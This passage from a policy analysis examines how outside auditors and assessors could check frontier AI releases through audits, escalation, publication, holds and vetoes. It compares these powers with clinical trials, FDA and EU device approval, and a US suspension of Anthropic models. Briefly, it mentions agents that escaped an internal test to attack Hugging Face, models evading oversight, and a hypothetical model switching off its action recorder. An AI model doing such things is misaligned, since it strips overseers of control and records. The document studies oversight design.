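Suppose one developer promises 20 business days of outside testing for every model but allows only 15 for one of them. Another promises outside tests "where appropriate" and never arranges any. The auditor may have to report the first developer for a material deviation, and the attorney general could seek a fine, while the second developer can pass the audit. Such audits can therefore encourage vague promises, even though they make clear ones more credible.

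A developer may also lower its standard. The Illinois Act gives it 30 days to publish a material change to its framework, with a justification. If a test shows that a new model has crossed a threshold at which the framework forbids release, the developer could raise the threshold, release the model the next day and publish the change three weeks later. A court might find it misleading to keep the old framework on the website in the meantime. But if the developer published the change immediately, the auditor would probably have no deviation to report, even if the justification was poor.

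Defenders of compliance audits can reply that published promises are worth little if nobody checks them. The law firm Cooley's *Illinois SB 315 signals next phase of AI regulation* (2026) describes the audit as a move from documenting safety processes to demonstrating that they work as intended. An auditor might find that a committee meant to approve releases never met, or that engineers had switched off a monitoring system. Such findings would be useful even if the framework were weak, and they would help the public distinguish a company with low standards from one that ignores its standards.

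Better external standards would solve more of the problem. *Frontier AI Auditing* recommends that auditors assess a company against regulations and industry best practice as well as its own policies, and that they choose their own measures. California's SB 813 could help, because it requires the state to convene safety experts and engineers from competing AI companies to help identify standards for auditors. Illinois requires its audits to follow generally accepted auditing standards and best practices, so its auditors might adopt the standards California identifies. But standards for how to audit would still not determine how much danger is acceptable.

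### Releases between audits

An annual audit can arrive long after the release it covers. Suppose an auditor examines a developer's 2028 conduct and finishes at the end of March 2029, and the developer publishes the report at the end of April. If the developer broke its rules when it released a model on 1 February 2028, the public may learn of this almost 15 months later. By then, the developer may have replaced the model several times. OpenAI, for example, released GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra less than three months apart.

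The audit can still affect decisions made before it if the developer expects someone to check them. A manager may be less willing to skip a test when an auditor will later ask for the result. But this deterrent is weak if the fine is small compared with the revenue from launching earlier, and the audit comes too late if the model causes a catastrophe in its first month.

*Frontier AI Auditing* recommends matching the timing of each check to how fast its subject changes. Auditors could examine company governance once or twice a year, review major decisions after a new release or a serious incident, and monitor a model's behaviour automatically and continuously. An audit conclusion would lapse when an important assumption behind it no longer held. For example, an auditor who approved a model's safeguards when the model could only answer questions would have to reassess them once the developer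 allowed it to browse the web and run code.

These extra checks would make audits more relevant to releases, but also more expensive. If a developer had to wait for an auditor before each release, the checks would also remove one of the main advantages of an annual audit, which is that the developer can keep releasing models while the auditor works. With five releases a year, a wait of 20 business days before each would add up to 100 business days, unless the auditor worked alongside the developer's own testers.

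### What audits can find that tests miss

An auditor can examine models that the company does not plan to sell. *Frontier AI Auditing* warns of "portfolio blindness", where outsiders examine the best-behaved product and miss a more dangerous system. The agents that attacked Hugging Face escaped from an internal test, so a check of OpenAI's next public product might not have revealed the weakness that let them out. In Illinois, a company's framework must cover risks from internal use, including the risk that models evade human oversight, and the auditor must check whether the company follows the framework.

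Auditors can also examine how a decision came about. When METR reviewed Anthropic's report on Claude Opus 4.6, it noticed changed survey answers that no test of the model could have revealed. An auditor with access to decision records could check whether managers had ignored a warning, approved a release before the results arrived, or treated missing evidence as reassuring.

Auditing depends less than evaluation on the immature science of testing AI. Alex Mallen of Redwood Research told NPR that it was "very difficult" to know whether results apply outside the setting of a test. It is usually much easier to establish whether a company ran a promised test and who saw the result before launch. An auditor's findings may therefore be more reliable than an evaluator's, but only because the auditor answers a narrower question. Knowing that a company followed its procedure does not help much if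 the procedure relies on a test that cannot detect the danger.

Other organisations could give audit opinions more influence over releases without giving auditors a veto. *Frontier AI Auditing* suggests that governments require audits when they buy AI for high-stakes work such as defence and healthcare. If a health service bought only from developers with a favourable AAL-2 audit, a developer that received an adverse opinion could lose a large contract, but could still release the model to everyone else.

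## Powers to escalate, publish and delay

If an assessor finds a fault shortly before a launch, an annual audit comes too late. The assessor could take the problem to someone more senior, publish it alongside the developer's reply, or delay the launch while somebody checks. A law or contract could give assessors these powers and still leave the final decision with the developer.

| Power | Who triggers it | What the developer must do | When it ends | How either side could abuse it |
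|---|---|---|---|---|
| Escalation | The assessor, if the first answer is inadequate | Have a named person or body examine the finding and answer it | When the highest body on the agreed route has answered | Managers soften the finding on its way up; the assessor sends up trivial complaints |
| Publication | The assessor, on a schedule or after a serious finding | Reply in public and remove only sensitive details | When the developer has carried out or publicly declined each recommendation | The developer drags out the redactions; the assessor exaggerates to get attention |
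| Hold | The assessor, by naming a question that a test can settle | Postpone the launch and help to answer the question | When someone answers the question or time runs out | The developer waits out the clock; the assessor calls one hold after another |

### Escalation

Charnock and colleagues compare four arrangements for assessors who work inside a company:

- No formal procedure. The assessor tells the staff it works with and hopes they act. When METR found a bug at Anthropic that left some AI agents unmonitored, the company fixed it in less than 24 hours. But METR's public report describes no formal route it could have used if Anthropic had refused.
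- A senior employee responsible for safety. This prevents the team whose work is at fault from keeping the finding to itself. However, the employee may want to play down an expensive problem, or may lack the authority to get it fixed.
- The board or another oversight body. This gives the assessor a second chance if managers do too little, provided the body is independent and can compel them to act.
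- A government body. In exceptional cases, such as an imminent threat to safety, the assessor would send officials a largely unredacted report. A government may be able to order repairs, but this prospect could discourage developers from hosting assessors at all.

They recommend starting with the senior employee and taking serious or unresolved concerns to the board. They also want a government body as a last resort, though they expect this to be hard to arrange while assessments are voluntary.

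The paper doesn't specify how serious a concern must be before it goes to the board. This is a significant gap, because the developer and the assessor may disagree about that threshold just before a launch. The simplest solution is to let the assessor decide whether the developer's answer to a concern is good enough. Some board meetings would turn out to be unnecessary, but that is a much smaller problem than missing a real warning.

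The assessor should also speak to the directors itself, as the AI Evaluator Forum asks, because managers could otherwise present the finding in their own words. If the agreed route fails, Charnock and colleagues want individual assessors to be able to report serious risks to the authorities without retaliation from the developer or their own employer.

### Publication

Escalation informs people inside the company, but customers and the public may still learn nothing. Charnock and colleagues recommend that embedded assessors publish a detailed report at least every three months, including their evidence, the main uncertainties and any recommendations the developer has not yet carried out. The developer could first correct factual errors and remove sensitive information, but it would have less power to change the report than under most of the agreements described earlier.

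The developer would then publish its follow-up report. The full proposal, though not the paper's summary, would require this report to include the developer's reasons for declining any recommendations. A developer that follows the EU's Code, by contrast, gives most of its reasons only to the AI Office.

The two sides may still argue about what belongs in a report. Charnock and colleagues mention near misses, which a developer might want to leave out because nobody was hurt, even if they revealed an important weakness.

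Quarterly reports suit an assessor who is always present, but a developer could launch a model the day after one report and sell it for three months before the next. To influence a launch, the assessor needs the right to publish a short report at any time, and the deadline for redactions must be short enough for that report to appear before the model is released.

### Independent committees in clinical trials

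Medicine has decades of experience with outside advisers who can interrupt a project but do not control it. According to Ellenberg's *Protecting Clinical Trial Participants and Protecting Data Integrity* (2012), investigators, funders or funder-appointed committees monitored the early randomised trials, and often many people knew the interim results. In 1967, an advisory group to the US National Institutes of Health proposed formal monitoring committees. The FDA's *Guidance for Clinical Trial Sponsors* (2001) explains that people closely involved in a trial might not judge its early results objectively.

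In a blinded trial, patients and their doctors do not know who is receiving the new drug and who a placebo. The company or institution responsible for the trial, called the sponsor, should not see how the two groups compare either. A data monitoring committee, usually doctors and at least one statistician, does see this comparison while the trial is running. Under FDA's draft guidance *Use of Data Monitoring Committees in Clinical Trials* (2024), the committee can recommend that the trial continue, change or stop, or pause until a particular uncertainty is resolved. The sponsor makes the final decision.

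Sponsors are generally expected to follow the committee's recommendation, and it is hard for them to reject, mainly because they have not seen the results. They could look at the results before deciding, but this might bias the rest of the trial and make the final result less credible. In Aghion and Tirole's terms, the sponsor has formal authority and the committee has most of the real authority.

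The sponsor also has to think about the regulator. If the committee recommends a change because of serious side effects, the sponsor must investigate whether it has to report them to the FDA. The FDA may also ask for the committee's records after the trial. A company that hopes to have its drug approved will not want to explain why it ignored a warning. A warning also stands out, because committees most often recommend that the trial continue as planned.

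Some trials go further. *Perioperative systemic therapy and cytoreductive surgery with HIPEC versus upfront cytoreductive surgery*, the protocol for a trial in patients whose bowel cancer had spread to the lining of the abdomen, leaves the final decision to a steering committee but requires it to notify the ethics committee whenever it rejects any part of the monitoring committee's advice. A similar rule could require an AI developer to notify a regulator each time it launched a model against an assessor's advice.

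Actual trials often fall short of this model. *Are investigators' access to trial data and rights to publish restricted* examined the documents of 42 trials. The sponsor could review the data during the study in 8 trials and could not in 14, and the documents were unclear for the other 20. In 23 trials, the sponsor could stop the trial early for any reason.

Few committees have rules for cases where the sponsor disagrees with them. *Charting the content of data monitoring committee charters for clinical trials* reviewed 13 committee charters. Only three set a deadline for responding to a recommendation, and only two dealt with disagreements. One of these provided for an outside arbitrator. The other allowed the committee to disband but barred its members from making public announcements about the sponsor's final decision.

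An AI assessor would have less influence than a monitoring committee, even with the same formal powers. A developer runs its own tests, so it can reject outside advice without looking at data it has promised not to see. American developers also do not need a regulator's approval to sell a model. The FDA wants monitoring committees to see evidence of a drug's benefits as well as its harms, but AI assessors usually know little about a model's benefits. It is therefore more reasonable for a developer to overrule assessors' advice on whether to launch, though not their findings about the danger.

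### A trial that stopped for seven months

A monitoring committee's warning can also lead to a damaging dispute. *The BRAIN TRIAL* (Shakur, Andrews and colleagues, 2009) describes a study of Anatibant, a drug meant to reduce swelling after a brain injury. The Swiss company Xytis sponsored and funded the trial, and the London School of Hygiene & Tropical Medicine ran it.

By 1 November 2007, the monitoring committee had reviewed 140 patients and was worried about their safety. It showed limited results to the trial's steering committee, which stopped recruiting until the monitoring committee could review all 228 patients already enrolled. A legal dispute between Xytis and the School then delayed that review. For a time, a High Court injunction barred both committees from deciding or recommending that the trial should end. In March 2008, the court lifted the injunction and dismissed all claims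 against the School.

The monitoring committee saw the data on 6 June 2008, seven months after its warning, and advised that recruitment could restart. Recruitment never restarted because Xytis withdrew its funding. Serious adverse events had affected 26.4% of patients on Anatibant and 19.3% of those on placebo. If the drug made no difference, chance would produce a gap at least this large about one time in five. Shakur and colleagues concluded that the trial provided no reliable evidence of benefit or harm.

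Some of the authors worked for the School, so this is one side's account of the dispute. But the events show how an open-ended pause can do harm even when the warning was reasonable. The question was clear from the start, and the monitoring committee could probably have answered it within weeks if it had received the data.

### Designing a hold

A hold on an AI release should have a fixed end date, and someone other than the developer or the assessor should answer the question behind the hold. None of the escalation options in Charnock and colleagues' paper lets an assessor delay a launch, so a law or contract would have to create that power.

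A delay can apply to only part of a release. For short trials, the FDA suggests pausing before patients receive a higher dose, so that a committee has time to review the results. An AI developer that releases a model in steps could likewise pause before extending access from vetted customers to everyone. The vetted customers would keep their access, so the delay would be less disruptive.

The rules also have to specify how much evidence justifies a hold. The FDA notes that it is usually appropriate to demand less proof to stop a trial for harm than to stop it for benefit. It also warns that repeated checks for harm increase the risk of a false alarm. Suppose an assessor runs 30 tests on a harmless model, and each has a 2% chance of wrongly indicating a danger. If the errors are independent, the chance of at least one false alarm is

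1 − 0.98³⁰ ≈ 0.45.

A stricter standard would reduce false alarms. *The REstart or STop Antithrombotics Randomised Trial (RESTART) after stroke*, a protocol for a trial of drugs that prevent blood clots, suggests that a difference of at least three standard errors may be needed before the committee recommends halting the trial. A harmless treatment would look that harmful by chance about once in 740 comparisons, so 30 tests would produce at least one false alarm about 4% of the time. However, the assessor would miss more real dangers under the stricter standard.

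A hold is easier to reverse than a decision to end a trial, so it can rest on weaker evidence. The assessor could repeat a surprising test once and call a hold only if the result is the same. If each test has a 2% chance of a false alarm and the errors are independent, the chance of two false alarms in a row is 0.04%. But a mistake in the assessor's own equipment would produce the same wrong result twice, so someone else should do the checking during the hold.

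### A fault found ten days before launch

Suppose a developer plans to launch a model for office work on 11 June. On 1 June, an outside assessor finds that the model switched off the program that records its actions in 6 of 200 simulated tasks. The developer suspects the program crashed by itself. The assessor's contract includes the powers to escalate, publish and delay. It gives the developer five days to make redactions and limits any delay to 14 days after the planned launch.

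| Date | What happens | Who learns of the problem |
|---|---|---|
| 1 June | The assessor sends its evidence to the head of safety | The head of safety and the developer's testers |
| 3 June | The head of safety blames the test and keeps the launch date; the assessor goes to the board and gives the developer a draft report | The directors |
| 5 June | The directors hear both sides and keep the launch date; the assessor calls a hold to find out whether the model switches off a recorder that works properly | A second laboratory, which is to repeat the test |
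| 8 June | The time for redactions ends, and the assessor publishes its report with the developer's reply | Customers, the government and the public |
| 16 June | The second laboratory publishes its result from 400 tasks | Everyone learns the answer |
| 25 June | The hold would end even without an answer | |

If the assessor could only escalate, the developer would launch on 11 June and customers would know nothing about the dispute. With the power to publish, the assessor could give customers three days' warning, enough time to postpone using the model but probably not to test it. If the developer had 30 days for redactions, the report would appear on 3 July, three weeks after the launch.

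Suppose the assessor is right, and the second laboratory sees the model switch off the recorder in 12 of the 400 tasks. That result settles the question, so the hold ends and the developer may lawfully launch the faulty model on 17 June. But two laboratories would by then have publicly reported the fault, and the developer would find it very hard to defend itself if the model later caused damage that the missing records could have helped to prevent, so most developers would probably repair the fault first.

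Now suppose the assessor is wrong, and the second laboratory finds no such case in 400 tasks. That would be extremely unlikely if the true rate were 3%, so the original result almost certainly came from a faulty test. The developer launches on 17 June, six days late. At $2 million a day, the false alarm has cost $12 million, and some customers may remember the first report and never read the correction. If the assessor had reported only to the board, its error would have led to little more than a meeting. The assessor should publish the correction as prominently as the first report and explain its mistake.

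The hold may have been sensible even if the assessor was probably wrong. Suppose the fault would cause $150 million of damage if it were real, and the developer would repair a confirmed fault 80% of the time. If *p* is the probability that the fault is real, the hold is worth its cost when

*p* × 0.8 × $150 million > $12 million,

or when *p* is above 10%. The true threshold may be lower, since rivals would gain some of the developer's lost sales. A six-month hold would cost about $365 million at the same rate, more than it could save even if the fault were certain. A low standard of proof is therefore reasonable only if the hold is short.

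An assessor that raised many false alarms would lose the directors' attention. A public record of its holds, and of how many uncovered a real fault, would show whether it was using its power to delay a release carefully. Penalizing it for honest mistakes would be riskier, because it might then keep quiet about a fault it thought had a 30% chance of being real. Charnock and colleagues suggest that contracts should protect assessors from legal action over tests within the agreed scope and findings they report through the agreed route.

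### Would developers share less?

A developer has a reason to show less to an assessor that can publish the developer's faults or delay its launch. Charnock and colleagues acknowledge that voluntary assessments could expose well-intentioned developers to legal and reputational risks while protecting those that refuse to take part. They add that a court may order an assessor or its client to hand over documents. A US court, for example, ordered the bank Capital One to produce a security consultant's report on a data breach. Even if managers cooperate, employees may censor themselves or move sensitive discussions out of the assessor's sight.

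One reply is that the developer and the assessor can agree on access before anyone knows the results. Charnock and colleagues, like the AI Evaluator Forum, want assessors to have the same access as senior staff. The developer would also grant further requests for relevant information unless it gave the assessor a specific reason for refusing. A developer that restricted access after a bad result would then break its contract.

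The hold could give the developer a reason to provide the information it had agreed to share. If the 14-day count paused whenever that information was late, withholding it would prolong the delay. The contract would have to limit this rule to information relevant to the named question, because otherwise an assessor could extend the hold indefinitely by asking for more.

However, written rights do not guarantee access. In the BRAIN trial, the London School did not receive all the trial data and information on serious adverse events. Shakur and colleagues list this among the deviations from the protocol.

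A developer can also refuse to sign the contract, or insist on a narrower one. Charnock and colleagues discuss an exit clause that would let a developer block publication of the findings as long as the public was told the purpose and dates of the assessment. The clause might attract hesitant companies, but they would be most likely to use it when the findings were bad. Charnock and colleagues ultimately favour a guarantee that developers cannot block publication.

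Developers can avoid these powers by turning assessors away, and only a law could prevent that. Illinois will give auditors a right to the material they need. A similar right for assessors who test models would make it much harder for developers to punish a strict assessor by sharing less information with it. Without such a law, an assessor may have to accept weaker powers in exchange for more access. That will often be a good trade if the assessor keeps the right to publish, because it needs access to find the faults that would justify a delay.

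## Powers to refuse a release

Unlike a hold, a veto has no end date. A private assessor, a government agency or a single minister could hold one, and they differ greatly in whom they answer to.

### The case for binding approval

Most outsiders whom a dangerous model could harm have never agreed to the risk. Newman and colleagues point out that the law does not let food and drug manufacturers be the only judges of their products' safety, and see less and less reason to treat AI as an exception.

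Blocking a model can hurt outsiders too. When the US government forced Anthropic to withdraw two models in June 2026, allies around the world lost some of their cyber capability, according to Axios' *Commerce Department greenlights limited return of Anthropic's Mythos* (2026). Harm to outsiders is therefore a good reason to let somebody who represents them decide, but refusing more models would not necessarily make them safer.

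Competition gives developers a further reason to launch too early. Suppose two developers could each spend a month repairing a fault. If both wait, each earns 12. If both launch immediately, each earns 10, because the faults put some customers off. If only one waits, it earns 4 and its rival earns 15. Each earns more by launching immediately, whatever the other does (15 rather than 12, or 10 rather than 4), so both launch, although both would earn more if they both waited. Requiring approval before either can launch can help them, whereas advice cannot, because they already know about the faults.

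The heads of Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind and xAI agreed in September 2026 that AI development should slow down, according to WLRN's *With doomsday AI scenarios floated, what regulations are lawmakers pushing?* (2026). Two months later, OpenAI released GPT-6.2 Astra, as the example would predict, though OpenAI may have thought the new model safe enough. A binding rule also helps only among the companies it covers. An American law could apply to anyone who sells a model in the United States, but it could not stop a foreign developer from publishing one elsewhere.

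Some releases are also irreversible. Once a developer publishes a model's weights, the numbers that make it work, anyone can copy them and no authority can get the copies back. A developer that keeps the weights private can still withdraw the model, as Anthropic began to do with Claude Fable 5 on the day the government told it to. Approval before release is therefore much more valuable for open models. For closed models, a power to withdraw the model after release may provide most of the protection, except where the damage is quick. If a closed model teaches a group to make a dangerous pathogen, the group will still know how to make it even if the model is withdrawn a week later.

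### The case against binding approval

METR's three very different estimates for GPT-5.6 Sol suggest that the tests are weak. Critics can say they are too weak to support a binding decision, but a developer that decides for itself has to rely on them too. A veto changes what happens when the results are unclear. An uncertain model stays off the market if every model needs approval, but goes on sale if an authority must prove danger before it can act. Weak tests are a reason to avoid numerical pass marks, and to refuse a model only for a grave risk that a second laboratory can confirm. They also make approval less reassuring than it sounds. Third Way concedes that calling a model safe is an assessment and not a scientific fact, but customers may well treat it as a guarantee.

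A shortage of assessors is a harder objection to answer. CAISI, the US government's testing centre, has a budget of $15 million, and Third Way wants Congress to give it at least $100 million a year. If six companies each released five frontier models a year, CAISI could spend $500,000 on each if it did nothing else. With $100 million, it could spend about $3.3 million. But more money would not immediately give CAISI enough experts. Hatheway (2026) writes in *The White House Wants to Vet AI Models* that nearly 70% of new AI PhDs go straight into the private sector, and that private owners hold almost 80% of the world's AI computing power. An agency would probably have to start with the few models that clearly go beyond anything already on sale.

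Approval also takes time. Third Way notes that developers release new models every few months, while the Food and Drug Administration (FDA) can take years to act. A deadline would help, but the law would then have to specify what happens when the agency misses it. Automatic approval would let dangerous models through when the agency is overworked, while automatic refusal would let the agency block a model by doing nothing. Letting vetted customers use the model while the agency decides reduces the harm from both mistakes, at least for a closed model.

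Developers may also gain influence over whoever holds the veto, as they can over an adviser. A lenient approval could then be worse than none, because the developer could point to it after an accident. Assigning assessors at random and paying them from a central fund, as in the Gujarat experiment, would probably reduce this danger but not remove it.

The opposite danger is that a government refuses a model for reasons unrelated to safety, such as a quarrel with its developer. A published standard, written reasons and a right of appeal make this harder to hide. The danger is a weaker objection to a statutory veto in the United States, because the government there has already blocked a model without any of these protections. Third Way says a government veto over releases is "already the status quo". Opponents of a statutory veto therefore have to show that it would be worse than the improvised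 one.

### Advisory committees and the FDA

American drug regulation separates the experts who advise from the agency that decides. A company must convince the FDA that a new drug is safe and effective for a stated use before selling it. The agency's own staff examine the data, and in difficult cases the FDA also consults a committee of outside experts, who usually discuss the evidence in public and vote. These committees advise the regulator, unlike the monitoring committees that advise a company during a trial. The FDA does not have to follow the vote. If it rejects a drug, it tells the company what is wrong, and the company can fix the application, ask for a hearing and eventually go to court.

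The FDA's decision on aducanumab, an Alzheimer's drug made by Biogen, shows how far the agency can depart from its advisers. The drug clears amyloid, a protein that builds up in patients' brains. Biogen stopped two large trials in March 2019 because an early analysis suggested that they would fail. Later data showed that patients on the high dose in one trial had declined somewhat more slowly than those on placebo, but the other trial still showed no benefit. In November 2020, the FDA asked its committee whether the favourable trial could serve as the main evidence that the drug worked. Ten members said no, one was uncertain and none said yes.

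The FDA approved the drug anyway in June 2021, through a procedure called accelerated approval. This allows approval based on a drug's effect on a substitute measure that is reasonably likely to predict a benefit to patients. The substitute was the reduction in amyloid, on which the committee had not voted. Three committee members resigned. Medicare, the public insurance scheme for older Americans, then largely limited coverage to patients in clinical trials, and a congressional investigation criticised the FDA's unusually close collaboration with Biogen. In January 2024, Biogen announced that it would stop selling the drug.

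The committee could not prevent the approval, but its public vote let insurers, doctors and Congress see that the agency had overruled it. The FDA based the approval on a different question from the one the committee had answered, so it did not have to dispute the committee's answer. AI regulation could have the same weakness. An agency could accept an assessor's finding that a model is dangerous in biology, then approve it because the developer promises to monitor its customers closely, even though no assessor has examined that safeguard.

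Aducanumab was unusual. Zhang, Schwartz and Ross (2019) compared FDA decisions with committee votes from 2008 to 2015 in *Association Between Food and Drug Administration Advisory Committee Recommendations and Agency Actions*. The agency disagreed with 22% of the recommendations, and in about three-quarters of those cases it was stricter than the committee. *Association of Advisory Committee Votes With US Food and Drug Administration Decision-Making on Prescription Drugs* (Daval, Teng and colleagues, 2023) covered 2010 to 2021 and found that the agency approved drugs after about 97% of favourable votes but withheld approval after only about 67% of unfavourable ones. Aaron Kesselheim, a co-author of the 2023 study, had resigned from the committee over aducanumab.

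The studies seem to disagree about which way the FDA departs from advice. Timing may explain part of this, since a drug that the agency first turns down and later approves can count as a refusal or an approval, depending on how long researchers follow it. The studies also cover different years and kinds of vote. Both show that the FDA usually does what its committees recommend, but not how much the committees influence it. The agency's staff see the same data and might often have reached the same decision alone.

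### Private certificates for medical devices

For most medical devices that carry more than a low risk, the European Union gives the veto to private firms. A manufacturer needs a certificate from a notified body, an organisation that a national authority has approved and supervises. The procedure for a high-risk implant goes roughly as follows:

1. The manufacturer chooses a notified body and pays it. It may not apply to two at once, and it must disclose earlier refusals.
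2. The notified body inspects the manufacturer's quality controls and examines the technical file, including the clinical evidence.
3. For some of the riskiest devices, a public panel of experts may give an opinion. The notified body can depart from it but must justify doing so.
4. If satisfied, the notified body issues a certificate for up to five years. The manufacturer adds the CE mark and can sell the implant throughout the EU.
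5. The notified body returns at least once a year, and at least once every five years without warning. It can suspend or withdraw the certificate.

Unannounced visits became compulsory after a scandal over breast implants. Poly Implant Prothèse (PIP), a French manufacturer, had a certificate from the German firm TÜV Rheinland. In 2010, French inspectors found that PIP had been filling implants with cheap industrial silicone instead of the medical silicone described in its file. Hundreds of thousands of women around the world had received PIP implants. A French court convicted the company's founder of fraud in 2013.

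TÜV Rheinland had announced its visits in advance, and PIP's staff hid the industrial silicone before the inspectors came. A German patient argued that PIP's purchase records would have exposed the fraud. The EU's Court of Justice ruled in 2017 that, under the rules of the time, a notified body had no general duty to make surprise visits, inspect devices or check business records, though it had to act if it saw signs that something was wrong. French courts disagreed for years about whether TÜV Rheinland owed the victims compensation, and in 2021 an appeal court in Paris held that it had been negligent. TÜV Rheinland maintained that PIP had deceived it too.

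TÜV Rheinland's power to refuse a certificate was of little use because the firm did not know what was in the implants. One fraud does not prove that private certification is generally worse than public approval, and a government inspector who announced every visit could also have missed it. But the manufacturer chose and paid TÜV Rheinland, which gave the firm little reason to look for problems.

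### What AI lacks

Both systems depend on conditions that do not yet exist for frontier AI.

| Feature | Drugs in the US | Devices in the EU | Frontier AI |
|---|---|---|---|
| Measure of success | Usually an accepted endpoint, such as survival or blood pressure | Legal requirements and technical standards | No agreed measure of acceptable danger |
| Product | A fixed substance and dose | A design that the manufacturer may not significantly change without telling the notified body | A model whose safeguards and tools the developer can change overnight |
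| Use | A stated disease and group of patients | A stated medical purpose | Almost anything a user can type |
| Assessors | A large public agency with outside advisers | Dozens of supervised firms | A few dozen organisations worldwide, mostly without a public licence |

The most serious difference between evaluating drugs and evaluating AI models is that AI models lack a clear endpoint. A heart drug that does not reduce heart attacks has clearly failed, but no comparable result shows that an AI model is too dangerous. A regulator could start with specific failures that most experts would consider unacceptable, such as safeguards that a novice can repeatedly defeat to get instructions for making a pathogen. It would have much more trouble with general questions, such as whether a model is trustworthy.

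A product that keeps changing is easier to deal with. An approval could cover a particular model with particular safeguards and tools, and lapse when the developer makes a major change. The regulator would have to define a major change carefully, because developers would be slower to repair faults if every new filter counted.

### The review discussed in Washington

On 4 May 2026, The New York Times reported that the White House was considering an executive order on vetting AI models before release. Hatheway describes one option, in which the National Security Agency, the Office of the National Cyber Director and the director of national intelligence would oversee the reviews, and a bad result would not necessarily block a model. She objects that a review without consequences is not real oversight, and that the companies under review would help design the process. On 5 May, CAISI announced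 wider voluntary testing agreements with Google DeepMind, Microsoft and xAI.

President Trump was due to sign the order on 21 May but rejected it hours beforehand, reportedly after his former AI adviser David Sacks raised concerns, according to BGR's *Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security Executive Order* (2026). He signed a version on 2 June. BGR, a lobbying firm, describes the signed version as scaled back, but Lennett's *Trump Signs Previously Shelved AI Executive Order* (2026) describes the earlier draft as nearly identical.

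Ropes & Gray's *Trump's AI Cybersecurity Order* (2026) explains that the signed order provides for classified tests run by the NSA and a period in which the government can examine a model before release. BGR puts that period at 30 days. Taking part is voluntary, and the law firm Pillsbury notes that the order expressly rules out any mandatory licence or clearance. The developer therefore decides whether to release the model. The order sets no standard that a model must meet, so there is no refusal to appeal. Keeping the tests secret prevents developers from training a model to pass them, but it also prevents outsiders from judging how good the tests are.

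### Eighteen days without Claude Fable 5

The US government took two models off the market ten days after signing an order that ruled out compulsory clearance. On 12 June, Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick wrote to Anthropic that it needed a licence to give any foreign national access to Fable 5 or Mythos 5, and threatened civil and criminal penalties. The letter did not explain why the restrictions were necessary, according to Bloomberg's *Lutnick's letter to Anthropic warned of curbs on top AI models* (2026). Anthropic then withdrew both models from everyone.

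The immediate cause of the suspension is therefore clear, but the government's reason for sending the letter is less clear. Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026) says the government gave the company only verbal evidence of the bypass, which Amazon's researchers had found. Third Way adds that the officials who heard about the bypass had not taken part in the earlier safety tests of Fable 5. The Next Web's *US lifts export controls on Anthropic’s Fable 5, clearing the model’s return* mentions a possible fear that a group linked to China might use the bypass, but only anonymous sources support this.

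The bypass alone probably did not justify a worldwide withdrawal. Anthropic reported that even the much weaker Claude Haiku 4.5 could write the one piece of attack code that the bypass had produced. Anthropic had an interest in that result, but other laboratories could check it, and the government published nothing to contradict it. Anthropic also said that CAISI's researchers had tested the old and new safeguards and found both extraordinarily strong. If so, the department's own experts thought highly of safeguards that its Secretary had treated as inadequate. Officials may have known something that they could not disclose, but outsiders cannot tell whether they did without knowing their reasons.

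The legal basis was also uncertain. Harvard Law Review's *Is Access to Fable an Export?* notes that the letter relied on a rule about military-intelligence users in certain countries, including Russia and China, yet restricted foreigners from every country. It was also unclear whether a company exports a model by letting someone send it questions. The user never receives the weights, and the department had previously treated cloud computing as a service outside these rules. The government could reply that a foreign rival can use a large number of the model's answers to train its own. A lawsuit filed on 23 June challenged the order, but the government lifted the controls a week later.

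Two Democrats and two Republicans from the House put twelve questions to Lutnick in *Letter to Commerce Department on Frontier Model Export Controls* (Office of Rep. Liccardo, 2026). They asked what evidence the department had, whether it had judged all models by the same standard, whether Anthropic had had a chance to fix the problem first, and who could restore access. A good approval law would settle most of these questions in advance.

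On 26 June, Lutnick let a list of approved organisations use Mythos 5 again, and on 30 June he lifted the controls on both models. Anthropic had agreed to look for security risks, help develop standards and report malicious activity. These promises mostly concern the future, whereas the new classifier dealt with the reported fault. Anthropic says it blocks the technique in over 99% of cases, though it also stops more harmless programming requests than before.

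*US lifts restrictions on Anthropic's advanced AI models* (Sobhan, 2026) reports that the government also asked OpenAI to limit its new GPT-5.6 to vetted partners. A developer that has just seen a competitor lose its best model for 18 days will find such a request hard to refuse, so an unexplained order can give officials influence over other releases besides the one it blocks.

### Proposals for a statutory veto

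Members of Congress and others have proposed several procedures to replace such improvised decisions, but none is law. Representatives Jay Obernolte and Lori Trahan introduced the U.S. House of Representatives' *FRONTIER Act* (2026) in July. Senator Bernie Sanders and Representative Greg Casar followed in September with a stricter bill, described in Tom's Guide's *A new bill could ban powerful AI in the US*. An older bill by Senators Josh Hawley and Richard Blumenthal, the U.S. Senate's *Artificial Intelligence Risk Evaluation Act of 2025* (2025), would make developers submit to government tests. Senate leaders have negotiated over another bill, according to Reuters' *US Senate negotiators consider requiring AI firms to mitigate known major risks*. Anthropic has also circulated its own draft, according to Reuters' *Anthropic quietly pitches its own AI safety bill to lawmakers, Politico reports*.

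| Proposal | Who tests | Who decides | Standard | Appeal |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Third Way | CAISI or licensed private verifiers | CAISI or the verifier | Whether the model is safe to release | None described |
| Sanders and Casar | A new Department of Artificial Intelligence | The same department | The department's safety requirements, plus a ban on superintelligence | Tom's Guide mentions none |
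| Hawley and Blumenthal | The Department of Energy | The developer, as long as it takes part in the tests | No pass mark | None |
| FRONTIER Act | Licensed private verifiers | The Commerce Secretary | Imminent catastrophic risk | A hearing, then a federal court |
| Senate negotiations | Government auditors and the developer | The government | Still under discussion | A federal court |
| Anthropic's draft | Registered private evaluators | A federal judge, at the Commerce Department's request | Imminent risk of more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or over $1 billion in damage | A judge must agree before the government can block a model |

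Third Way and the Sanders–Casar bill would make a developer wait for approval before releasing a model. The Hawley–Blumenthal bill forbids deployment unless the developer takes part in the government's tests and hands over requested material, with a fine of at least $1 million a day for violations. But it does not require a good result, so a developer could lawfully release a model the day after receiving a damning report.

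The FRONTIER Act lets developers release models unless the Commerce Secretary intervenes. A licensed verifier that finds an imminent catastrophic risk at one of the largest developers must tell the Secretary within 72 hours. The Secretary can then suspend the model, even if the developer uses it only internally. Third Way mainly criticizes the bill for not requiring anyone to decide, before a launch, whether to block the model.

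Its appeals procedure is much more detailed than the others. If the Secretary serves a provisional order on 1 March, the developer has until 11 March to request a hearing. If it does so on the last day, the Secretary must decide by 10 April. The order lapses by 15 April unless the Secretary has replaced it with a final order, which lasts 90 days and can be renewed if the Secretary finds that the danger persists. Until then, courts can review the provisional order only on constitutional claims. An 18-day suspension like that of Fable 5 could therefore begin and end without judicial review, although the Secretary would have had to name the danger, say what would end the order and notify Congress within three days.

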